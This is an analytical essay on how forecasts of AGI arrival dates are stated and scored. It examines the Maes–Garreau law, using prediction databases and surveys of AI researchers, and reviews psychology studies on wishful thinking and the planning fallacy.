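# Why people predict transformative technology too soon and too surely, and how expert forecasts of AI dates compare

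## What a predicted date claims and how it is scored

Technological forecasting means estimating when a technology will become possible, how well it will work and how widely people will use it. Some forecasts concern transformative technologies, which would change the economy or human life about as much as industrialisation did. Among these, forecasters now argue most about human-level artificial intelligence. Investors, lawmakers and people choosing a career act on the dates they hear. Critics complain that those dates are too early and that forecasters are too sure of them, but a forecaster can make either mistake without making the other.

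The 2026 edition of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, came out on October 8 with nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The public list of open forecasts, *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026), gives neither a definition nor a probability for this prediction. The other eight name something a reader could check, such as a Visa or Mastercard dispute rule on purchases made by AI agents. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the essay that launched the edition, comments on three of the nine predictions but not on the AGI one.

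In *My AI Opinions*, published in June, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Benaich and Alexander both mention 2027, but Benaich names it as the year, while Alexander gives it a 25% chance.

### Points, bounds, medians and distributions

F(y) is the probability a forecaster gives to the event having happened by the end of year y. It starts near zero and rises over time. The full distribution is the whole curve, and the median date is the year the curve reaches one half, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Alexander gave three points on his curve, which were 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Half of his probability therefore lies between 2027 and 2045, and a quarter falls after 2045 or on "never".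 The curve is lopsided, with seven years between the 25% mark and the median but eleven between the median and the 75% mark.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, which are enough to draw a usable curve. It then fits a gamma distribution (a curve with a long right tail, set by two parameters) to each person's three pairs and averages the fitted curves (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, the method can't represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

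A point date is a bare year, like Benaich's. It could be the forecaster's median or the mode, the single year in which F climbs most, and for a lopsided curve the two can be far apart. Alexander's numbers are an example. Spreading each quarter of his probability evenly over the years it covers gives about 16 percentage points a year from June 2026 to the end of 2027, under 4 a year from 2028 to 2034, and a little over 2 a year from 2035 to 2045. This method is crude, but a smoother curve would hardly change the order. His most likely single year is therefore 2026 or 2027, while his median is 2034. A headline that gave 2027 as "Alexander's most likely year for AGI" would be consistent with these numbers but very misleading.

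Something like this happened to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted by their organisation, AI Futures Project, in January 2026, gives their median dates for AGI when the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 those medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers reported the change by comparing the old mode with the new medians. Lifland's median had moved by three or four years, and counting from 2027 instead roughly doubles that shift.

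Bounds cause a different confusion, because "AGI by 2040" gives a year without a probability. A speaker who means "I'd be amazed if it took longer" may put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 95% and have a median around 2030, while another who means "probably by then" may have a median of 2038. Recording 2040 as the median for both would place the first speaker's median about ten years too late. Lower bounds are even less specific. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", which is as consistent with a median of 2029 as with a median of 2090.

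Sometimes a verbal probability comes with the bound, which helps a bit. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In it Amodei gives 2026 or 2027 as possible dates for AI comparable to a "country of geniuses", and adds "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Almost certainly" presumably means 90% or more, and "possibly" could mean nearly anything. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, ran into the same trouble in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. Some of the company's statements used "we expect", which suggests more than 50%. Others used "could", which he read as perhaps 25% or more. He settled on 50% for the sake of argument, a reasonable choice, but his and not Anthropic's. (His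 own figure was about 6%.)

### The event behind the date

A predicted year is meaningful only if the event is defined, and in AI, small differences in wording move the year a long way. AI Impacts uses two definitions in its surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so they could be met before most workplaces adopt the technology.

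High-level machine intelligence is defined by tasks, and full automation of labor by occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two are nearly the same achievement on paper. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labor only by 2116.

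AGI forecasts are harder to score because there is no common definition of AGI. Two people could agree on every detail of the next twenty years and still give AGI dates a decade apart. Alexander sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while Kokotajlo in 2023 was forecasting when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares the Benaich line with a forecasting panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform the top 10% of professionals in non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

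Alexander's post also shows how much a predicted date depends on whether it refers to what AI can do or what it actually does. He gives a separate distribution for the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He puts a 25% chance on the gap lasting under three years and a 50% chance on it lasting under ten. Adding ten years to his AGI median of 2034 suggests that AI will be doing half of those jobs in roughly the mid-2040s, though medians do not strictly add.

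A vague definition can sometimes be made checkable after a forecast is published. Greenblatt translated Anthropic's description into specific abilities: fully or almost fully automating AI research, doing the same for the remote part of scientific research inside most companies, and automating the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI is obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as failed. This is a lot of work for an outsider to do on someone else's forecast, and Anthropic could still reply that it meant something else, a correction Greenblatt invites.

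Lee proposes five tests of "AGI 2027" to apply at the end of 2027: scope, delegation, trust, invisibility and irreversibility. They measure how far AI has worked its way into people's lives, which is how his website understands AGI, but nothing in the prediction shows that Benaich meant the same. Benaich's team audits its past predictions in State of AI Report (2026), and there it sets a good rule that each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The AGI prediction has no threshold, and its deadline is loose because the team marks old predictions when the new edition appears. Recent editions have come out in October, so a system that arrived in November 2027 would fulfil the prediction after it had been marked. Lee expects that in a year some people will say AGI is already here, others will say it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either group wrong. In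 the prediction's defence, he suggests that it may be more a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, which is plausible. He also suggests that leaving AGI undefined may be the honest course when the choice of definition decides the answer. This defence seems weak, since Alexander faced the same disagreement over the word and simply stated which meaning he was using.

### Too early and too narrow

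A prediction can be scored once its event and date are clear. Signed error is the predicted date minus the actual date, so a negative error means the predicted date was too early. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events occur. For example, about 80% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% probability happen. Overprecision is giving a narrower range of dates than one's knowledge justifies.

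Suppose that in 2000 two people, Anna and Boris, each forecast when five inventions will arrive. For each invention, they give a median date and a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true date. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Invention | Arrived | Anna's median (80% range) | Boris's median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2008 | 2004 (2001–2012) | 2011 (2010–2012) |
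| B | 2012 | 2007 (2002–2018) | 2009 (2008–2010) |
| C | 2015 | 2011 (2004–2024) | 2018 (2017–2019) |
| D | 2019 | 2013 (2005–2026) | 2015 (2014–2016) |
| E | 2024 | 2018 (2008–2023) | 2025 (2024–2026) |

Anna's signed errors are −4, −5, −4, −6 and −6 years, an average of −5, so she is too early every time. But she is not overprecise, because her ranges contain the true date in four cases out of five, as 80% ranges should. Boris's errors are +3, −3, +3, −4 and +1. They average zero, so he has no lean towards early or late, but he is overprecise because his ranges contain the true date only once in five. His medians miss by nearly three years on average, and his ranges allow for only one.

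Calibration reveals both faults, at different points on the curve. About half of the inventions should have arrived by a forecaster's median date. Three of the five had arrived by Boris's median dates, and none by Anna's. Anna's medians are therefore too early, though her ranges pass, while Boris's only fault is that his ranges are too narrow. Adding five years to Anna's dates would correct them. Boris needs ranges several times as wide around the same dates, and moving those dates back to be "more conservative" would make his forecasts worse.

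Five forecasts are a small sample, but they still provide some evidence. If each of Boris's 80% ranges had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the five outcomes were independent, his ranges would contain one or none of them less than 1% of the time. An unbiased forecaster would have five late arrivals out of five, as Anna did, about 3% of the time. But real forecasts are rarely independent. Someone who overestimates the pace of computing in general will predict speech recognition, translation and driverless cars too early, so those misses are closer to one mistake than three.

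To score the pair from 2026, suppose that AGI on Alexander's definition arrives in 2040. His median is six years early, but the true date still falls inside the range that holds the middle half of his probability. "AGI 2027", if it meant the same thing, is thirteen years early and gives no range to check. A bare year therefore hides overprecision. A listener may suspect that the speaker privately has a range only two years wide, but the speaker has not said so, and no later event can show whether they had one.

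Scoring forecasts before a technology arrives is also unfair to early dates. If 2030 comes without AGI, a forecast of 2027 will have been at least three years too early, but no one can confirm that a forecast of 2090 was too late until AGI exists. Every known miss before then will therefore be an early one, even if the early and late misses would eventually have balanced out.

A tally of hits and misses discards most of this information. Benaich's team has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is more public accounting than most forecasters offer. The team says its misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American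 export controls. Scored by signed error, the prediction was about three years early (−3 years), which is a much milder verdict than "wrong". Because the predictions carried no probabilities, the 48% rate of full hits doesn't show whether the team was calibrated. The rate would be much better than expected if the team had privately given each prediction a 30% chance, and much worse if it had thought them nearly certain.

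Even when a forecaster gives a probability, one outcome cannot settle whether the forecast was good. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post that collected people's forecasts, had given about a 75% chance to a set of advances in language models before February 1, 2026, and correctly pointed out that the forecast had not yet expired. Even after the deadline, a miss would be weak evidence against the forecaster, because a calibrated forecaster's 75% predictions fail one time in four. Greenblatt makes the same point about Anthropic, arguing that a missed 50% forecast should not by itself change anyone's opinion very much.

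### Dates tied to a life

Some people give an age-linked expectation, a date set by reference to their own age or remaining life, instead of a calendar year. For example, a 60-year-old who says in 2026 that AGI will come "before I am 70" is predicting it by 2036. That year is only an upper bound. The speaker has given no probability or median, and may privately expect AGI in 2029 or 2035.

"I will live to see it" is harder to handle because the latest date it allows is uncertain. If the same speaker lives to 85, the sentence comes true for any date up to 2051. For a 25-year-old who also lives to 85, it comes true for any date up to 2086. Remarks like this tend to be left out of the record because they don't give a number. For example, the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's forecasts notes that between 2013 and 2017 he thought AGI within his lifetime was plausible, but it lists his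 median for those years as "unknown".

Such a sentence still has a Maes–Garreau point, the latest date on which it can come true while the speaker is alive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed, as the Maes–Garreau law, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Testing this law requires knowing the speaker's age, the predicted date, and whether that date is a best guess or only a bound.

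## Whether people predict a technology for the end of their own lives

The idea behind the Maes–Garreau law comes from a talk that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave in 1993 at Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival in Linz, Austria. The talk was titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to go on living after their bodies died by copying their minds into computers (mind uploading). Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, wrote in his book *Flesh and Machines* that the years matched for every one of them.

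*The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) quotes Brooks's account and reports that Maes neither wrote up her talk nor kept the data. So nobody can check how many people she plotted, how close the matches were, or whether she missed predictions that didn't fit. Taken literally, the result is also a little too good, because even if all these people had chosen their dates out of a wish to survive, some would surely have expected to reach eighty-five and picked later dates.

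Maes's colleagues cared about AI because of what they thought it would do for them. They agreed that uploading was far off, but expected that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop it immediately. They called that moment the Singularity, and they needed to stay alive until then. In his book *Radical Evolution*, the journalist Joel Garreau suggested more broadly that when people start to imagine any technology that seems achievable, they tend to predict it within their own lifetimes.

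Kelly turned the two hunches into a law and, with a researcher's help, gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birthdates. Assuming that everyone lives to 100, half of the predicted dates came before the predictor's death. Kelly presents this as support, but his law is about "most" favourable predictions, not half, and a more realistic lifespan, such as 80, could only lower the share. He also admits that he hasn't looked at many predictions about other technologies.

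The result depends heavily on the lifespan assumed. Maes used 70 years, while Kelly used 100 for his chart and about 80 for baby boomers elsewhere in the same essay. Someone born in 1950 would therefore reach the end of life in 2020, 2050 or about 2030. An analyst who can choose among these lifespans after seeing the predictions will find many that fall near the end of the predictor's life.

### Near the end of life, or merely within it

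Maes's plot supports the strong claim that predicted dates cluster at the end of the predictor's life. Kelly's law is the weaker claim that they fall sometime before the predictor dies. The table shows what the strong claim implies for four people who all expect to die at 80, and how old each would be in 2046.

| Age in 2026 | Date under the strong claim | Years away | Age in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
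| 30 | 2076 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 2061 | 35 | 65 |
| 60 | 2046 | 20 | 80 |
| 75 | 2031 | 5 | 95 |

Under the strong claim, people predict one year less until the event for each year older they are. This relationship is steep enough that a modest sample of people of different ages should reveal it. If age has no influence and all four people name 2046, the 60-year-old's date still coincides with the end of his life, so one such match is very weak evidence for the claim.

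The weak claim is nearly trivial for young people, because a date of 2042 falls within the lifetime of anyone now under 64, again assuming death at 80, whether or not thoughts of death influenced the prediction. Only older people would have to bring their dates forward to keep them within their lifetimes, so theirs are the predictions to examine.

Either claim should be tested against chance. An analyst could take a set of predictions, randomly shuffle the predictors' ages among them, and count how many dates fall near the end of a predictor's life, or within it. The law would be needed only if the real ages produced more such dates than the shuffled ones.

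### The lifespan test

The best-known test is *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or could be interpreted as giving one. Many of the others had no date because the database also covered philosophical arguments, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies.

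Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single "median" year by hand. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer from a survey. If a predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. Some people had given dates only for a partial AI or a superintelligent one. He left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

Phrases like "within thirty years" were hard to classify because they could mean an end date or a range. If a 50-year-old says this and we treat it as an end date, AI arrives when the speaker is 80, which matches the strong claim exactly. If we treat it as a range and take the midpoint, AI arrives when the speaker is 65, fifteen years too early to match.

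Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Twelve of these (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

This is a reasonable conclusion about the strong claim, since if everyone had followed the pattern, nearly all 55 predictions would have been in that window. It is harder to say whether 22% is more than chance would produce. Their graph covered thirty years on either side of expected death. If dates were spread evenly over those sixty years, about 18% would fall in the window, or ten of the 55 predictions. Twelve or more, which is the 22% observed, would fall there by chance between a quarter and a third of the time. But 22% is also what we would expect if one predictor in twenty aimed for the end of life and the rest were scattered evenly,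 so the test can't exclude a small group of people like Maes's colleagues.

The 18% is also a rough benchmark. Some predictions fell more than thirty years from the predictor's death, and an even spread over a full century would put only 11% of predictions, or six, in the window. Twelve looks like a real excess by comparison. But dates and ages both cluster. About a third of the expert dates in the database were 16 to 25 years ahead, and anyone aged between 55 and 64 who names such a date can pick the year they turn 80 without thinking about death. Armstrong and Sotala's paper reports no comparison with randomly reassigned ages, which would have accounted for this clustering.

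Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012) gave an earlier version of the analysis, with a smaller but cleaner sample. Sotala kept only each person's earliest prediction and assumed they would die at 80, or at their current age if they were already older. Of the 37 predictions left, six (16%) were within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong thought fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but he called this a very weak effect.

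Sotala also posted the individual gaps in a comment under Armstrong's post, so Maes's mark of seventy can be tried instead of eighty. Eight of the 37 dates fall within five years of the predictor's seventieth birthday, compared with three for the sixtieth and three for the ninetieth. This small cluster is the closest match to her plot in any surviving data, but it includes only about one in five of the dates, whereas Brooks remembered every case matching. One would also expect such a cluster from people of around fifty who say "twenty years", and choosing the window after seeing the numbers makes any cluster look more impressive than it is.

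Kelly's weak claim, that most people predict a technology within their own lifetimes, also fails. Sotala counted 46 people by their earliest prediction and found that 19 expected AI during their lifetimes and 27 after their deaths. This count is somewhat biased against the law, because he included people of unknown age if their date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. But the split is almost exactly even among the 37 people in the cleaner sample.

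The difference between the 16% and the 22% may come from repeated entries. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, notes that several people appear in the database more than once, among them Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the larger sample consisted of the 37 predictions plus 18 repeats, six of the repeats, or a third, must have fallen in the window. A few people who made several predictions, and whose dates happened to fall in the window, could have produced the whole increase.

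Grace's main complaint was that the 2012 paper's other claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had treated a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" as a record of whether the predictor was an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The error doesn't affect the lifespan test, which doesn't use that column, but the test does depend on other hand-made labels in the same spreadsheet.

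### The correlation with age

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the same collection. The group removed survey summaries, duplicates, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It then added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65.

It also dropped Armstrong's medians and instead recorded up to two dates implied by each statement, the last year in which AI is less likely than not and the first year in which it is more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. This avoids a problem with the midpoint rule, which could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But an upper bound can still make a prediction look later than it is.

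In this dataset, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017. It would be −1 if the strong claim held exactly, and 0 if age and time to AI had no linear relationship. Real people would follow the strong claim only loosely, so the correlation would be somewhat weaker than −1. For example, if the predictors' ages had a standard deviation of 15 years and their dates scattered around their expected deaths with a standard deviation of 30 years, the correlation would be about −0.45. With at most 65 predictions, the 95% range around the measured value runs from roughly −0.26 to +0.23, which comfortably excludes −0.45 but is consistent with a mild tendency.

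Predictions of very distant dates weaken the test. AI Impacts warns that a few extreme outliers dominate the averages in its dataset, and they can also obscure a correlation. If the scatter around expected death were 45 years instead of 30, the strong claim would imply a correlation of only −0.32, not far outside the range.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, and that if it does, it is very weak or masked by some other effect. Researchers' choice of field could be masking it. Among predictions in the dataset made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. If AGI researchers are also younger on average, young people would tend to name near dates because of their field, which could cancel out a tendency among old people to name near dates because of their age.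 A single correlation over the whole dataset can't separate the two effects.

### Career stage in surveys of researchers

A database of public predictions includes only people who chose to make one. Surveys also include people who would never have volunteered a date. Two surveys since 2016 have compared researchers' forecasts with the length of their careers.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. They used seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, and other traits to predict the logarithm of the number of years each person gave until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The coefficient for seniority was +0.097, with a standard error of 0.131. One standard deviation more of seniority therefore went with about 10% more years, whereas the law implies fewer, but this difference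 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

The survey is only weak evidence against the strong claim. Respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, so a typical one was probably in their early thirties, with about 48 years left before turning 80. If one standard deviation of seniority is eight years, the strong claim implies that a respondent one standard deviation more senior would forecast 40 years instead of 48, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.18. The 95% range around the actual estimate runs from about −0.16 to +0.35, so the survey only just excludes that value. A sample this young also reveals little about how people near seventy behave, and the non-respondents whom the team looked up were more senior, averaging 11.1 years in the field.

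The survey's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, almost exactly the time a typical respondent had left to live. This match is accidental and disappears when respondents are split by region. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74, by which time a typical respondent would be over 100. Differences in life expectancy are far too small to explain the 44-year gap.

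*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used years since the undergraduate degree as a proxy for age. Among 289 researchers, the coefficient was −0.089 (standard error 0.077), and it shrank to −0.070 with other predictors added. Older researchers gave slightly earlier dates, as the law predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two surveys found small effects in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues caution that their models may have too many variables for the sample size, and that even their significant results, such as earlier dates from researchers educated in Asia, would not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

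They also contacted people from the 2016 survey again and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. A person's expected year of death barely changes when they get three years older, so a forecast based on it should barely change either. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that people based their forecasts on when they expected to die.

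Career length is an imperfect substitute for age, especially for people who came to AI late. No survey of AI researchers since 2016 seems to have published forecasts broken down by respondents' age. A survey that recruited researchers over sixty would be a better test of whether people predict AI for the end of their own lives than another large survey of people in their thirties.

### Hope, imagination and the case of Kurzweil

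Maes thought the predicted dates came from a wish to escape death. If she was right, the effect should be strongest for technologies that could prevent death. AI Impacts therefore argues that the law might hold for uploading even though it fails for human-level AI, which would not necessarily do so. This is plausible, but Maes's colleagues hardly distinguished between the two, because they expected AI to lead to uploading. The MIRI database includes both people who expected this and people who didn't, which could make a real effect look weaker.

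AI Impacts suggests another test of wishful thinking: checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In the 2019 survey, respondents divided their probability among five outcomes for humanity, scored from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". Zhang and colleagues included each person's expected score in their fullest model. The score's coefficient was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123. This estimate is close to zero, but the uncertainty is wide. A one-unit rise in the score could go with anything from a quarter fewer years to a quarter more.

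The question was also about humanity in the long run, and someone can expect AI to be wonderful for humanity without expecting to live to see it. A better test, which neither survey included, would be to ask people whether they hope AI will extend their own lives, then check whether age affects the dates predicted by those who say yes.

All of the colleagues hoping for uploading were men, and Maes also suggested that women might want it less because pregnancy and birth already give them a biological way of copying themselves. If wanting a technology leads people to predict it sooner, men should give earlier dates than women, which the surveys can partly check. In both surveys women's dates were, if anything, earlier, with coefficients of −0.25 in 2016 and −0.37 in 2019 (where the category was "female/other"). These results don't support Maes's explanation, but the evidence is thin, because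 neither is statistically significant and only about 5% of the 2016 respondents were women.

Kelly offers a rival explanation that does not involve hope. He argues that the world now changes too fast for people to picture life after their own deaths, so whatever they do picture falls before then. His explanation covers unwelcome and neutral events as well as welcome ones. His examples are events that people in 2007 expected around 2040, by which time most baby boomers would be dead. They include China's economy overtaking that of the United States and the world's population reaching its peak, and nobody's hope of immortality depends on either. But forecasters of any age might have chosen 2040 because it is a round number a few decades away.

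People readily name dates they will not live to see, which is a problem for Kelly's law. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, and seven of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database were for dates after 2100. Kelly's law is about the dates people predict, so these examples count against it even though, as he could reply, writing down a year is easier than picturing it.

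Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, seems to fit the law best. Armstrong and Sotala quote his "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, the year he turns 81. (In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.) He predicts the Singularity for 2045, when he would be 97, so he would see it only if he lived about as long as Kelly's chart generously assumes. He has been open about wanting to survive until then. He and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a book of health advice, *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever".

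All this is consistent with Kurzweil choosing dates to suit his life expectancy, but it is equally consistent with his own explanation, that he extrapolated the growth of computing power. A reader born in 1980 who accepts this extrapolation would also predict 2029, when they will be 49, and nobody would find that suspicious. The hope may also follow from the forecast. If the computing trend convinced him that medicine will defeat ageing in the 2040s, when he will be in his nineties, he has an excellent reason to look after his health. To show that the hope shaped the forecast, a critic would need evidence beyond his age and diet that he adjusted his assumptions, such as the amount of computing a brain requires, until the date fell within his lifetime.

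People can also predict that a technology will not arrive in their lifetimes. In January 2018 Brooks, whose account preserved Maes's result, published a list of dated predictions about technology. He labeled some "NIML", for "Not In My Lifetime", which *Predictions Scorecard* defines as not until after December 31, 2049, when he would be 95. These predictions are also tied to the predictor's age, but they place the event after the Maes–Garreau point. Because Brooks set a calendar date for the end of his lifetime, readers can score them without waiting to see how long he lives.

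## How a strong view turns into an early and confident date

People's expected lifespans explain few of the dates they give for AI. Psychologists have studied four other processes that could explain the early and confident dates: wanting the event to happen, planning from the details of a project rather than from how similar projects went, reasoning from a vivid story, and being more certain than one's knowledge justifies. Their experiments used card games, student theses and political questions, so applying the results to AI dates requires a further inference.

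### Wanting it and dreading it

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) cite these figures in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and explain why they don't prove wishful thinking. Voters may come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, or the same news may make a candidate look both attractive and likely to win. To isolate the effect of a wish on predictions, an experimenter has to create the wish, for example by paying participants only if a particular outcome happens. Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of such experiments on outcomes that participants couldn't control.

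Many of these experiments followed a 1951 design in which children drew from packs of cards after learning that a picture card would either win or lose them a point. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults in a repeat of the experiment showed a much smaller difference. Across all packs, 61% expected a picture card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

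Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. For example, if 40% of people predict a card that will cost them money, about 60% will predict it when it wins them money. But when experimenters asked how likely the card was, instead of whether it would come up, wanting it made almost no difference, an average of 0.01 standard deviations over nine samples.

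A bare date such as "AGI 2027" resembles a prediction that a particular card will come up, so a wish could easily influence it. Wishes should have less influence on percentages like Alexander's, though more than the card games suggest. A participant who knows that half the cards are pictures can simply answer 50%, but nobody can look up the odds of AGI.

Five experiments on contests, such as darts and trivia quizzes, are a closer match because participants didn't know the true odds. Wanting one side to win raised the probability they gave it by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Results varied widely, from 1.30 in one darts experiment to −0.21 in a quiz where people were too optimistic about their teammates in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. If the average effect carried over to dates, and forecasters' medians had a standard deviation of 20 years, wanting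 AI would bring a date forward by about four years, which could move a forecast from 2039 to 2035 but is too little to move one from 2080 to 2030.

The effect might be larger for distant events. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect the outcome to prove them wrong, and the outcome of a forecast for 2045 won't be known for a long time. But the evidence for this restraint is weak. Rewards for accuracy barely changed the results of the card games, and in *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found that football fans' predictions were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. For AI itself, the 2019 survey of researchers showed no clear link between hope and earlier dates.

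Dread could make people predict an earlier date or a later one. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people patterns on a screen and paid them to identify each as one of two types. One type carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or, in other versions, of losing money. Participants identified the threatening patterns less accurately than the harmless ones, which suggests that they were avoiding bad news. The tendency was stronger when the patterns were harder to identify. The evidence about AI is also hard to interpret, so these results imply that people who dread AI will expect it to arrive later.

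Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found the reverse. Their participants judged an event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral. They explain this by the fact that underestimating the chance of a disaster can do much more harm than overestimating it. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five further studies of how people judge their own risks and found no sign of motivated optimism.

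Engelmann's participants could do nothing about the shock, while the bad event in the 2009 experiment was controllable. Dread may therefore lead people who think they can still prevent the harm, such as AI safety researchers, to predict an earlier date, and lead people who feel helpless to predict a later one. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

A worried forecaster can also name an early date without believing anything false. Someone who shares Alexander's probabilities and wants society to be ready in time might sensibly plan for AGI in 2027, even though their median date is 2034. If they tell people "2027", listeners will think they expect AGI seven years sooner than they do.

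### Planning from the inside

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go as planned even though most similar projects have run late. They distinguished between predicting how long a task will take by thinking through its steps (the inside view) and by looking at how long similar tasks took (the outside view).

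Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested how well people predict when they will finish their own work. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they expected to submit. They also asked for two other dates, one if everything went as well as it possibly could and one if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

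| Prediction | Average time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half met even their worst-case date, which nearly everyone should have met. But students who predicted a longer time tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so an inside-view date can be a useful guide to which of two projects will finish first, even when both dates are too early.

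In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment and wrote down what they were thinking. While predicting, 93.5% mentioned their plans for the assignment and 8.9% mentioned past experience. Some had first recalled that they usually finish about a day before the deadline, but this alone didn't make their predictions more realistic. Students stopped predicting too early on average only when they also had to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. Their predictions were still just as far off, but were as likely to be too late as too early.

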